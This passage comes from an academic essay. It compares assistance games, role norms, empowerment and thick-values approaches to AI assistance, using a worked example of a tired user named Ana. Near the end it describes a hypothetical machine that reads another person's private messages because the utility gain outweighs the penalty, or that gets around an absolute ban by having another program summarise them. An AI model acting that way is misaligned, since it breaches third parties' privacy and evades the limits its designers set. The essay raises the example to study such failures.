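| Assistance game | Helps, or urges her to sleep, depending on its model of tiredness | What she prefers |
| Role norms | Suggests a shorter report or an extension, then helps if she insists | What a good assistant owes her and others |
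| Empowerment | Completes predictable text, or keeps asking whether she is sure | What she will be able to do |
| Thick values | Asks why the report matters, then helps with that | What she thinks worth upholding |

In the assistance game, suppose working tonight is either 2 units better for Ana than sleeping or 2 units worse. From data about tired people, the machine starts with a 20% probability that working is better. If it assumes she is noisily rational with β at 1, her request multiplies the odds by e², and the probability rises to about 65%, so it helps. If it assumes two sleepless nights have reduced β to 0.1, the probability rises only to about 23%, so it urges her to sleep. It could ask her again, but she would still be tired when she answered. The decision depends on whether the machine treats her exhaustion as a source of mistakes, which is partly a normative assumption.

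The standards of a good assistant conflict here, because Ana's values may outrank her request but the assistant should also respect her autonomy. Offering her an easier way to meet the deadline and then accepting her decision seems a reasonable compromise. The answer could change if she had to drive a school bus in the morning, since the children's parents could reasonably object. It also depends on the assistant's role, as many people would expect a health coach, but not a spellchecker, to ask about sleep.

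The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues describe would complete the predictable parts of the report, because its objective doesn't account for sleep. The machine that Heitzig and Potham describe would compare what Ana could achieve tomorrow if she finished with what she could achieve if she slept. It would also check that she meant her request. In one of their examples, a machine asks for confirmation twice before obeying someone who makes errors 10% of the time, and it would ask more often if the person made more errors. If missing the deadline would cost Ana her job, helping her finish might preserve more options. But if she were writing a eulogy for her father's funeral, finishing it may be the best reason she could have for staying awake, even though it would give her almost no new options afterwards.

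An assistant with a thick model of her values could recognise this. If she said that Ben was relying on the report, it might draft a message to him about which parts he needs first. If she said that she couldn't bear to look weak, it would have to decide whether this reflected a value or social pressure. If it mistook a value for social pressure, it would dismiss something she cared about because of its theory of values.

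### Can an assistance game absorb the alternatives?

Defenders of assistance games can reply that all these proposals can be formulated as assistance games. Role norms become constraints on what the machine may do, and a thick model of values becomes a prior over θ that gives little weight to cravings. Ellis and colleagues themselves call empowerment methods a special case of assistance, in which empowerment stands in for the person's reward.

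With a single person and a single decision, maximising Heitzig and Potham's measure of power can be equivalent to solving an assistance game. If ζ is 1 and every goal on the list is equally likely to be Ana's, it maximises the average probability that she achieves her goal, as an assistance game with a uniform prior would. If ζ is 2, the two are no longer equivalent, because two goals that Ana is certain to achieve count for more than four that she has an even chance of achieving, although the average probability is the same.

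After Ana has chosen coffee on enough mornings, a machine in an assistance game also has a reason to stop stocking tea, whereas an empowering machine would keep both. A designer could make the first machine behave like the second only by stopping it from learning about θ, which is the main purpose of the game. Ana would then be safer from wrong conclusions about her, but she would get less help with what she wants.

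Translating a norm into a utility function can weaken it. If the function subtracts 50 points for breaching Ben's privacy and adds 60 for what Ana gains by reading his messages, the machine reads them. An absolute ban on reading them prevents this, but the machine still looks for the best result the ban permits, so it might have another program summarise the messages. An assistant guided by what Ben could reasonably reject would have grounds to refuse that too, provided it could reason about his objection. Ben also has no way to renegotiate the ban within a game in which Ana is the only human player.

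A reward function can also give the right ranking but leave out the reason for it. Ana may rank finishing the report above sleep because Ben needs it tomorrow, or because she is afraid of looking weak. Either reason would lead to the same choice tonight, but only the second would still apply if Ben's meeting were postponed. In principle, the game can represent her reasons if a designer adds them to the description of each state. Edelman and colleagues object that this would usually require too many states to be practical.

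The translation also has advantages, because it forces a designer to say exactly how much a norm or value counts. Other people can then calculate what the machine would do and find cases where it goes wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the contractualist approach still lacks a general theory of this kind, and expect one to draw on game theory, bargaining theory and formal models of argument.
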